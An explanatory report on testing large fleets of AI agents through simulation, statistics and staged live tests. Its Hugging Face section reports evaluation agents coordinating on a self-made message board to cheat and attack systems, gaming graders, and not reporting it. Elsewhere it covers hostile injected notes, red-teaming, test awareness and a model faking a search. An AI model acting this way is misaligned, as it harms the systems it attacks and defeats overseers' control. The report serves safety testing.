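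Agents may also change as they work. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), eight copies of a Qwen model discussed a budget for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had only read the background material. Agents that made the same number of calls while working alone shifted nearly as much, and the difference between them and the discussion group could be chance. An agent that has worked for a week may therefore differ from a fresh copy tested in a sandbox, even if it has never interacted with another agent.

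That study also explains why a huge simulation can provide very little evidence. Agents in one run influence each other, so Zheng and colleagues count the whole run as a single observation. Ten runs with 1,000 agents each usually show more about how much results vary than one run with 10,000.

Simplified tools remove some of the ways agents can affect each other. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) had to add shared channels and group memory to OASIS before its agents could coordinate. A fake bank that only accepts or rejects payments can't show what happens when agents leave messages for each other in the payment notes. The sandbox should copy what each real tool permits, as well as what the company uses it for.

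Simulations often leave out people. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27, 2026, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A designer simulating this incident might reasonably have written a rule that staff stop the agents after an alert, which could have ended the simulated incident before the attack began.

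Agents may also notice that they are in a test. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation often reasoned about how they would be graded. Many had already found the answer they needed, but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They might not have had that reason to continue in ordinary business use. An agent that suspects a test could also behave better than usual.

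After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during the same evaluation. Using the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce this more than 100-fold. The public version changes several things at once, so the reduction doesn't measure test awareness alone. But a test of the model without its usual instructions and software could be wrong by a factor of 100, even with the right number of agents.

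### The Hugging Face incident as a reality check

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what a very large group of real agents can do, although it happened during an evaluation and not in a company's daily work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 communicated with each other and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These numbers are approximate because METR, an independent evaluator, relied heavily on AI to analyse the records and says a small part of the activity is missing.

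METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them, or at least 480, joined in. If there were, for illustration, 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. Had each agent decided independently with that probability, about 19 of the 533 would be expected to join.

Part of this gap comes from selection. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But the agents also cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. A model of independent agents would also predict little variation between repeats, with about 650 to 750 attackers in 95% of them. With real agents, one repeat might produce no attack because no agent starts a board, and another might produce a much larger attack.

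The agents' behavior also had a common cause, the 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Even a simulation with 20,000 agents would have missed this pressure if it had given them only tasks they could finish. For the refund shop, the equivalent might be a group of claims that no agent can settle because the order records are missing.

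Influence was also uneven. METR estimates that a single agent sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through others. Averaging contacts per agent would hide such a coordinator, as it would in the epidemic model. Other agents refused to take part, so a simulation in which every agent joins would also have been wrong.

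None of the 1,200 agents told OpenAI about the problem, and only a handful considered doing so, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. A designer might have expected some to report it. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security response in early July didn't know how significant this was.

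To reproduce the incident's main features, a simulation would have needed realistic shared services, impossible tasks, long runs, new agents arriving while old messages remained, and staff who might misread an alert. Most of these don't require a huge fleet, but getting the agents to start communicating might. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a trial with 100 agents has only a 1% chance of including such an agent.

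The tester can get around this by posting the first message in the sandbox and watching who responds. If 1,200 of 20,000 agents (6%) took part, a trial with 100 agents might attract only six. The tester would need to repeat the trial several times, and include some agents with impossible tasks, before concluding that the fleet ignores such messages.

### Predict first, then compare

A good way to check an extrapolation is to predict the result of a larger run before seeing it. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents and predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was at most 12%, compared with at least 31% and 68% for two other common formulas. This strongly supports their formula over this range, but going from 5 agents to 30 is only a sixfold increase, and going from 100 to 10,000 is a hundredfold increase.

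The refund shop could run fleets of 25, 50 and 100 agents, then predict the number of errors at 400 before running a fleet that size. Suppose 100 agents make 2 wrong refunds an hour. If errors grow in proportion to the fleet, 400 agents should make 8 an hour, but if they grow with its square, 400 should make 32. These predictions are far enough apart for a modest number of runs to distinguish them. At the earlier price of $20 for a run with 100 agents, 30 runs at each of the four sizes would cost $3,450, while 30 runs with 10,000 agents would cost $60,000.

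A correct prediction for 400 agents doesn't rule out a threshold at 4,200. The shop should list the limit of every shared service, work out the fleet size that would reach it, and test each service with a lower limit. It should also run all 10,000 agents at least a few times if it can, because the list may be missing some limits.

The shop also needs to choose a result that depends on the agents' behaviour. Itkin examined EconAgent, a simulated economy known for reproducing Okun's law, a link between unemployment and economic output. Agents that made no meaningful decisions produced the same link, because it followed from the simulation's accounting. Similarly, when demand triples, the shop's backlog grows by the same amount whether the agents decide claims carefully or at random, so the number of wrong refunds is a better test.

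The shop can use past incidents to check whether the simulation is realistic. Someone who didn't build it could choose a morning when the order database froze, and give the designers only the information available beforehand. The designers would predict the number of duplicate refunds, when the first complaint would arrive and which agents would be involved, then compare their predictions with the records. Unlike the designers of the 13,000-agent evacuation, they wouldn't have seen the outcome in advance. The shop should also include ordinary mornings, since a simulation that predicts trouble every day would also predict it on the mornings when the database froze.

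A simulation that matches past events still doesn't prove that a different response would have worked. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out that no one can observe the outcome of a choice that wasn't made. *SocioVerse2* treats its comparisons between alternative futures as results within the simulation that need outside evidence before they can support claims about the real world. The shop can get some of that evidence from incidents where staff intervened partway through. If an engineer once paused payments at 11:00, the simulation should reproduce both the losses before the pause and the change afterwards.

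## How much of what can go wrong can simulation cover?

Eight simulated runs can include every pair of 30 listed stressors, and 300 runs without a failure are good evidence that a fleet fails less than about 1% of the time under the conditions tested. Neither provides much evidence about how the fleet would handle an attacker who adapts or a problem nobody thought to list.

### Four ways to count coverage

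Coverage is a share of a stated set, so the figure depends on what the tester puts in the set.

| What the tester counts | Example from the refund fleet | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions | Each of 30 stressors occurs in at least one run | Two stressors that do harm only together |
| Combinations | Every pair of stressors occurs in at least one run | Harm that needs three stressors, or a certain order |
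| States reached | Some run has a long backlog while payments are paused | Wrong refunds that no check detects |
| Risk weighted by probability | The runs include the hours that cause most of the expected losses | Losses whose probability nobody knows |

Even a list of basic conditions is hard to cover. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes a program that reads the design of a group of agents and lists every tool each agent may use, every tool it must not use, and every route for handing over work. It then writes tests for each item. In ten small systems, the tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool links and 36 of 48 handover routes. The tests were also designed to get agents to break 248 restrictions, and succeeded for 23. A restriction counts as tested only if the log shows a refusal, a block or an attempt, because an agent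 that never uses a forbidden tool may have had no reason to.

The tester sets conditions directly, but states arise during the run. Suppose the shop records whether the backlog is empty, short or long, whether the order database is current, whether the shared notes contain hostile text, and whether payments are running. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. However many stressors the shop has applied, if no run reaches a long backlog with payments paused, it doesn't know what its agents do in that situation.

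Programmers do something similar when they count the lines of code their tests execute. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the code that handles models' replies in ten open-source agent systems. The developers' own tests executed 44% of its lines on average, ranging from 5% to 93%. The researchers then planted small bugs in this code, and the tests caught only about a third of them. A test can execute a line without checking that the result is right, so the 44% probably overstates how well the code is tested. Code that coordinates agents, which fleets depend on, was among the least covered.

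Test coverage can be much lower when measured by expected loss than by operating time. Suppose the refund fleet loses $100 in an ordinary hour and $100,000 in a bad one, and 1% of hours are bad. Ordinary hours contribute $99 to the average hourly loss and bad hours contribute $1,000. Tests that cover only ordinary hours would cover 99% of the fleet's time but about 9% of its expected losses.

### Every pair in eight tests

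Thirty stressors that are each on or off have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. At the illustrative price of $20 for a run with 100 agents, running every combination once would cost about $21 billion.

Most of those settings may not need testing. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and found that one or two factors caused most of them and that nearly all involved six or fewer, according to the agency's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. A tester can therefore aim to cover every small combination of factors instead of every complete setting.

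A covering array is a table that does this. Each row is a test and each column is a stressor. In an array that covers pairs, any two columns contain all four possibilities somewhere: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give an exact formula for the smallest such array. For *k* stressors, the number of tests is the smallest *n* for which

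C(*n* − 1, *n*/2 rounded up) ≥ *k*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Seven tests give C(6, 4) = 15, which is too few for 30 stressors. Eight give C(7, 4) = 35, which is enough.

To build the array, the tester turns every stressor off in test 1, then turns each one on in a different set of four of the remaining seven tests. There are 35 such sets, enough for all 30 stressors. Any two sets of four tests out of seven must overlap, so every pair of stressors is on together at least once. No two stressors have the same set, so each stressor in a pair is also on at least once without the other, and both are off in test 1.

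But each of the seven tests has about 17 stressors on at once, so a fleet would probably fail all seven and the tester would learn little about why. Testing each pair with all other stressors off takes 435 runs and costs $8,700 instead of $160. As a compromise, the tester could turn on five stressors at a time. Each test would then include ten pairs, so covering all 435 would take at least 44 tests.

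Testing every pair of conditions may also not be enough. An eight-test array could include every pairing of the frozen database, the surge in claims and the hostile message without ever combining all three. Covering larger combinations takes surprisingly few tests. For 34 on/off switches, Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* says that 33 tests cover every combination of three settings and 85 cover every combination of four. But it is hard to know when to stop, because nobody can know in advance how many factors it takes to trigger every fault (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004). NIST's figures also come from conventional software, and agents that read free text may not follow the same pattern.

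The array's guarantee depends on how the tester defines the stressors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If the refund shop lists "hostile message" as either on or off, every pair that includes it can count as covered even if the shop tests only one wording at one time of day. Listing the wording and the time as separate factors, each with several values, takes more tests but covers much more of what an attacker could do.

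Also, running each test in a covering array once is enough only if a harmful combination does harm every time it occurs. Agents behave differently from run to run, so a pair of stressors might cause a failure in only 10% of runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once, the tester would need to run the test 29 times, because the chance of missing it every time (0.9²⁹) is then just under 5%. Running all eight tests 29 times each takes 232 runs and costs $4,640.

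### What a clean record proves

Suppose the fleet fails in a share *p* of runs. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

If a simulation runs n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. The rule works well for more than about 30 runs.

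After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, at 95% confidence. A fleet that fails in 0.5% of runs still has a 22% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Each tenfold improvement in the bound multiplies the cost by ten. The table uses the earlier prices of $20 for a run with 100 agents and $2,000 for one with 10,000.

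| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost with 100 agents | Cost with 10,000 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60,000 | $6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 | $60 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $60 million | $6 billion |

If each simulation run represents one day, a failure rate of 1% means failures on three or four days a year. Many companies would want a much lower rate, but few could afford enough runs with 10,000 agents to demonstrate it.

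The bound applies only to the conditions that the runs sample. Three hundred repeats of the morning with the frozen database can show only how often the fleet fails on that morning. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which injected faults into agents' tools, reused the same 24 tasks with different models and faults. Its analysis therefore grouped the results by task instead of treating every trial as new evidence.

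### What counts as one observation

When agents can fail together, the bound should be based on the number of runs rather than the number of agents. Suppose the shop runs its 30 decision agents through ten simulated mornings and none misbehaves. Counting each agent separately on each morning gives 300 observations and a bound of 1%. But the agents are copies that read the same notes, so they might all misbehave on the same morning. If so, the shop has only ten observations, and the exact bound is 26%.

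*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports 141 trials, none of which produced the event being counted. This suggests an upper bound of 2.7% on the event's rate. But the trials came from only nine distinct configurations, and counting configurations instead of trials raises the bound to about 30%.

The right figure may lie between the two extremes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) corrects for groups of related results with the same formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna use for teams of agents. With 30 agents per run and a correlation of 0.1, the shop's 300 agents count as about 77 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 4%. However, the shop can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because without any failures it can't tell whether agents tend to fail together. It can avoid guessing the correlation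 by counting each fleet run as one observation, as Zheng and colleagues do.

Copies of the same model can make strongly correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a system of three agents that sorted cases by urgency, where joint errors were about 3.5 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently. A company that multiplied the agents' individual error rates would greatly underestimate how often they err together.

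Testing agents one by one can miss a fault they share. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses banks whose staff build thousands of agents on one platform. A template that gives agents too much access would affect every agent without showing up in any single agent's record. The paper therefore proposes also testing the platform's own limits.

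Some faults are independent, and for these the tester can count actions instead of runs. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of misreading an amount each time it acts. A fleet that takes a million actions a day will average one such error a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. If each of 100 agents acts 100 times in a run, 300 runs contain 3 million actions and have a 95% chance of including at least one error. The same $6,000 of testing can therefore show that independent errors occur less than about once per million actions, but only that fleet-wide failures occur less than once per hundred runs.

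### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Engineers who test aircraft and cars have faced this problem for decades, since they can't wait for enough real collisions. Three of their methods could work for fleets of AI agents.

Importance sampling makes rare problems more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. In the earlier example, the verifier is down for 1% of posts and one post in 1,000 contains hostile instructions, so both occur on one post in 100,000. In the simulation, the tester gives each a 50% chance, so about 100 of 400 simulated posts have both. Suppose 60 of these lead the system to publish the attacker's text. The combination has a probability of 0.00001 in normal operation and 0.25 in the simulation, so each failure is weighted by 0.00001/0.25 = 0.00004. The estimated failure rate is 60 × 0.00004/400, or six per million posts.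 With ordinary sampling, the tester would have to simulate about 167,000 posts to expect one failure.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. They propose including more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting for the skew afterwards. Researchers have tested self-driving cars in a similar way, by simulating other drivers who cut in far more often than real ones do.

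The method assumes that the tester knows the normal probabilities. If the verifier is actually down for 2% of posts, the estimate should be twice as high. The skewed sample must also include every way the system can fail. A failure with neither stressor present would count nearly 100,000 times as much as one with both, so one such failure would dominate the estimate.

Splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. The refund shop first chooses a measure of severity, such as the money wrongly paid out. It simulates 200 varied mornings and keeps the worst 20. It then makes small changes to these, such as the timing of a surge, and rejects any change that makes the loss smaller than the cut-off. This gives a new set of 200 bad mornings, from which the shop again keeps the worst 20. Suppose it makes three such cuts, and 40 of the 200 mornings in the final set lose more than $100,000. The estimated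 probability of such a loss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002,

or one morning in 5,000. This takes about 800 runs and $16,000. Ordinary sampling would take 5,000 runs and $100,000 to expect a single example.

Aviation researchers have estimated the risk of mid-air collisions with a method called splitting. They keep the simulated flights in which two aircraft come unusually close and continue several copies of each from that moment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate the probability that a model's reply will run on far too long or repeat itself, with as few as 200 evaluations per model. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, so the paper presents its results as a way to compare models, not as a forecast of real use.

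Splitting works only if failures build up gradually and the severity measure captures that buildup. If one message turns a morning with no losses into a disaster, that morning might look no worse than any other at the first cut. Agents' randomness also causes problems, because a morning may be among the worst 20 only by bad luck. Eshra and colleagues avoided this by making each model always choose its most likely next token, which a company's fleet normally wouldn't do.

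In adaptive stress testing, a learning program tries to make the system fail. In each run, it chooses disturbances, such as a delayed message or a burst of claims. It earns points for causing a failure and loses points for using unlikely disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find failures that could plausibly happen. Two independent events that each have a one-in-ten chance score better than one event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the pair is ten times as likely. Researchers have used the method on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The program controlled the simulated pilots' behaviour and looked for near-collisions.

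The result is an example of a likely failure, not an estimate of how often the fleet fails. The tester still has to specify how probable each disturbance is, and the program may miss a failure it never gets close to. For the refund shop, a realistic example might be more useful than a probability because the engineer can fix the problem it reveals.

These methods are less mature for language models. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a program to produce realistic examples of a model's rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple approach of sampling until the behaviour appears, then training a model on the examples. That approach still requires finding some examples through repeated sampling, which is slow.

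### Forecasting from small samples

A tester can also measure how close the fleet came to failing and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for single models. They send each test message to the model many times and record the share of replies that show the unwanted behaviour. A message that seems harmless after one try may trigger the behaviour once in 1,000 tries. They use the trend among the ten most effective messages to predict how often the most effective message in a much larger set would trigger it.

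The prediction relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows. If *p* is the success rate of the best message, −log *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 hostile messages fools a decision agent 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 fools it 1% of the time. Then −log *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a success rate of about 5% for the best of 10,000 messages, and dividing once more gives about 13% for the best of 100,000. The shop would learn that a fairly dangerous message probably exists, even though it hasn't seen one.

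When Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Even with a margin that wide, a company may be able to tell whether to expect one bad refund a year or one a day. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the method should be tested again on newer ones.

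The forecast assumes that future messages resemble the test messages and that the pattern continues beyond the sample. It also requires many samples. Sending 1,000 messages to one agent 1,000 times each, at 2,000 tokens a time, costs $2,000 at the earlier price. Doing the same with full runs of a 100-agent fleet would cost $20 million, so it makes more sense to forecast how individual agents respond and use those forecasts in a simulation of the fleet.

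*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events by sampling within a model's internal activity. These estimates could improve forecasts like Jones and colleagues', but a company that rents its models usually can't see that activity.

Williams and colleagues compared simulation-based forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. But on average, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming nothing would change. In the worst case, the simulation predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about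 21 times as high. Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of that error, so a larger sample would not have fixed it.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these probabilities describe events drawn from a stable source. Equipment failures and customers' claims come reasonably close to this. Attacks don't, because an attacker who sees one message fail can write a different one.

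If 300 hostile messages from a test generator all fail, the bound of 1% applies only to further messages from that generator. Even an attacker who used the same generator could succeed by persisting. If each message has a 0.5% chance of working, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 will work. A cleverer attacker would look for whatever the tests left out. No number of clean runs can establish the probability that such an attack works, because the attacker chooses each message based on the defences and what they have already learned.

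Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, though they say real attackers may. Searching for the worst message can help, but they note that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss real failures by looking in the wrong place. Eshra and colleagues also note that automated attack tools show where a model fails but not how likely the failure is.

A company can instead report how hard it tried to break the fleet. The shop might say that two people who knew the refund policy spent 80 hours and sent 4,000 messages, revising them after each failure. It would also say which kinds of attack they tried, how many worked, and whether any still worked after the repairs. It should describe what access the testers had, since someone who can read the agents' instructions has a large advantage. A reader could then judge whether a determined criminal would try harder.

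In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 120 scenarios in each of seven areas of risk, such as privacy and misuse of tools. About 20% of the scenarios were single messages, 60% were moderate conversations and 20% were complex attacks. These details are much more informative than the average score of 56.25% they report for one area, governance. They work for a security company, but the main problem with the score is that they replaced any scenario that provoked nothing worrying from a test agent. The score therefore comes from attacks selected partly for their success, and can't be used to predict how often real attacks would succeed.

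### What generated tests leave out

Companies will probably ask language models to write many of their tests, and the models may leave out the same things each time. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) had three models write 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each for agents in banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology. They compared the suites with five checklists of 25 legal and regulatory requirements each, covering the United States and Vietnam.

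On average, a suite covered 34% of its checklist. Five items appeared in more than 90% of the relevant suites, but 22 appeared in none. Combining all the suites would therefore raise coverage to 82%, and writing more suites in the same way might not raise it much further. The suites usually covered well-known subjects such as money laundering and privacy. The missing items included consumer disclosures, banks' capital ratios and administrative duties.

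A model judged which items each suite covered. A second, stricter model put the average at 25%, but the two models' results largely matched on which items were hardest to cover. A financial expert checked 25 of the items marked as missing and agreed that all 25 were missing. Coverage therefore seems to be low, though the exact figure depends on the judge.

An audit of the checklists found that 24 of the 125 items misstated the rule in force, and another 46 cited sources that were wrong or out of date. If a suite tests for a misstated rule, an agent could pass and still break the law. Someone who knows the rules should check the list before anyone calculates a coverage percentage from it.

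Tests also often failed to expose weaknesses that they covered on paper. Luong and Sanyal planted 25 faults in agents and asked a model which ones each suite should reveal. For suites by the strongest of the three writers, the model predicted that the tests would expose 67% of the faults that left agents open to attack, but they exposed only 20% when run. Part of this gap may come from the model overestimating the tests, since the expert rejected some of its positive predictions but none of its negative ones. The tests involved one agent and one message at a time, so they don't show how well generated suites would cover a fleet.

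### Stressors nobody listed

A suite that covers 100% of a checklist may still miss most of what could go wrong, because the percentage measures only coverage of what is on the list. Before July 2026, few testers would have listed "agents set up their own message board" as a stressor.

Some failures that nobody listed in advance appear in ordinary runs if somebody looks for them. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had no category for this at the time, but Williams and colleagues found that an open-ended check of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. The refund shop could look for such failures by having people read a random sample of logs without a checklist.

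A rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. The tester counts the kinds that have appeared in exactly one run and divides by the number of runs. If six kinds have each appeared in only one of 300 runs, the chance is about 2%. If every kind has appeared many times, more runs of the same simulation will probably add little.

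This rule can't account for events that the simulation can't produce. If the fake bank always answers in the same format, no run will show what the agents do when the real bank changes its format. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that new tools could cause failures that no old conversation would trigger.

Once someone thinks of a missing stressor, adding it takes very little work. A thirty-first stressor doubles the number of possible settings to more than 2 billion, but the eight-test array has room for 35 stressors, so the shop could add five before it needed a ninth test.

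## How should tabletop exercises, simulations and live tests be combined?

A company can use each method to prepare the next. A tabletop exercise produces a list of stressors and an estimate of how quickly people can respond. Simulations that take little compute show how severe a stressor has to be before that response comes too late, and sandboxed runs show whether the real agents create conditions that severe. Small live tests then check whether the sandbox results hold in real use, and a second tabletop exercise checks how well people respond.

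### From one step to the next

| Step | Question for the refund shop | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | What could go wrong, and who may stop payments? | Stressors, expected response times and the largest acceptable loss |
| Simulation with fixed rules | How many decisions can a hostile note corrupt before the loss is unacceptable? | The threshold |
| Sandbox with the real agents | How many does it corrupt? | Measured rates, and predictions for the live test |
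| Limited live test | Do the real systems behave as predicted? | A corrected sandbox and a recorded failure from it |
| Second exercise | How long do people take when they see only alerts and complaints? | Measured response times, which go back into the simulation |

The shop with 10,000 agents can decide 60,000 claims an hour during a surge. In the first exercise, the finance director accepts a loss of up to $60,000 from one incident, and the engineer expects to need 30 minutes to pause payments. The fleet decides 30,000 claims in that time. At $40 a refund, the loss reaches $60,000 if the note makes agents wrongly approve 5% of those claims. If the engineer could pause payments in 10 minutes, agents would have to wrongly approve 15% of claims to reach the same loss.

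Arithmetic is enough for this case. A rule-based simulation becomes useful once the shop adds the frozen database and the customers who claim twice. The shop can then reserve runs with real agents for combinations whose outcome is uncertain.

Suppose the note misleads the real agents in 3% of decisions in the sandbox. That is below 5%, but the sandbox isn't a perfect copy. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger for less trustworthy simulations. A factor of 2 gives 6%, so the shop should restrict who can write to the shared notes or find a faster way to pause payments. The choice of 2 is a guess, but writing it down lets others challenge it. If the sandbox shows no failures, the shop should instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate that its clean runs support, because any multiple of zero is zero.

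A live test should begin with a stressor that does little harm and that staff can undo in minutes, such as switching off 300 of the 3,000 decision agents in a normal hour. The other 2,700 can decide 54,000 claims in that hour and only 30,000 arrive, so no backlog should form. If one does, the real fleet has a bottleneck that the sandbox lacks, and Reid and colleagues advise investigating such discrepancies before going further. The hostile message should stay in the sandbox because, even if it came from a test account, an intake agent could copy it into the shared notes, where it could mislead decisions about real customers.

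Reid and colleagues also warn that people supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise the full fleet, which can hide coordination problems. The shop should therefore record every correction staff make during a live test, because each one is a mistake the fleet would have made without them.

In the second exercise, the facilitator plays back a failure from the sandbox at its original speed. Staff see the alerts and complaints they would see in a real failure, and nobody tells them the cause. The facilitator no longer has to guess what the agents would do. But a recording can't react to the participants, so the organisers should prepare several versions, perhaps one where payments stop at 10:20 and another where they stop at 10:50.

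Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a problem and how long they take to gain competent control of it. Suppose the shop's staff need 55 minutes in total instead of the 30 the engineer expected. At the 3% measured in the sandbox, the fleet would lose $66,000, which is over the limit even without a safety factor. The shop would then rerun the simulation with the new response time.

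### Decisions that should stay with people

Software should pause payments automatically once losses reach an agreed limit. At 60,000 decisions an hour, the fleet decides another 5,000 claims in the five minutes someone spends reading an alert. But people should choose the limit, because it involves weighing lost money against delaying refunds that customers need. For a similar reason, Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable.

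People should also decide whether to begin a live test and when to restart the fleet after a stop. It makes sense to let software stop the fleet, since an unnecessary stop only delays some refunds, but not to let it restart the fleet, since restarting too early would resume the original damage.

Human approval of individual decisions is harder to rely on. If the larger shop sends 1% of its decisions to five reviewers, they share 600 an hour and have 30 seconds for each. Hsu and colleagues would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the logs show that reviewers accept almost everything by reflex, they would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

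Hsu and colleagues also describe planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them, while software blocks the resulting action. The refund shop could include a few claims that clearly break its policy. The researchers warn against using the results to punish staff, and say it is an open question whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work.

People with the final say can also make mistakes. Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in the tasks it trains its models on. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer. The shop could require a written reason for dismissing an alert and have a second person check a sample of dismissals.

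### What the published guidance recommends

Reid and colleagues recommend testing first in simplified simulations, then in a realistic sandbox, then in a small pilot with extra controls, and finally in full deployment with monitoring. They also recommend that testers work independently of the development team or have incentives to find real faults, because developers with a deadline have a reason not to search thoroughly. They don't say how often a company should repeat the tests.

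AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, does give a schedule, though it sells some of the tools it recommends, so its advice is also marketing. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends injecting faults at least once a month, outside the live system. Before each experiment, the company running the agents should write down which backup should take over, how much performance may drop and how quickly the agents should recover. It should also block the release of any new version that fails. AWS recommends a quarterly game day, when the operations team deliberately causes failures in an environment much like the live one and practises responding under time pressure.

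Tying experiments to releases probably matters more than running them monthly. If the shop changes its agents' instructions every week, a monthly experiment alone would miss most versions.

A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, distinguishes between broken components, failed coordination between agents, and disrupted business processes. According to AWS, companies most often miss disrupted processes, because every component keeps working. For example, a manager might approve a policy change a day late, or a supplier might rearrange its forms. AWS also advises turning each real incident into a permanent test, which would gradually fill some of the gaps in the shop's original list of stressors.

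A September 2026 draft by Hsu and colleagues, sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, focuses on what a company records. It proposes an "Agent Reliability Profile" for AI agents in finance. A profile specifies how independently an agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. For a group of agents, it also covers who may delegate work to whom. A supporting record lists the conditions, actions and safeguards that testers covered and marks the gaps. The refund shop's record might show that testers tried a frozen database, a tripled load and three wordings of a hostile message with 100 agents, but did not test customers' own agents or a fleet of 10,000.

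If the agent fails a minimum safety requirement, the company can't issue a profile, however good the average results are. Profiles also expire. In the two worked examples, they last a month or until a significant change, such as a new model. Readers can tell whether a company only described its controls, tested them itself, or had an independent assessor test them. A company could easily combine this record with Reid and colleagues' stages and AWS's pass marks.

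None of this guidance includes data showing that companies following it have fewer incidents. AWS lists benefits but doesn't measure them. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to try profiles on real deployments, and they ask which of their measures best predict real incidents.

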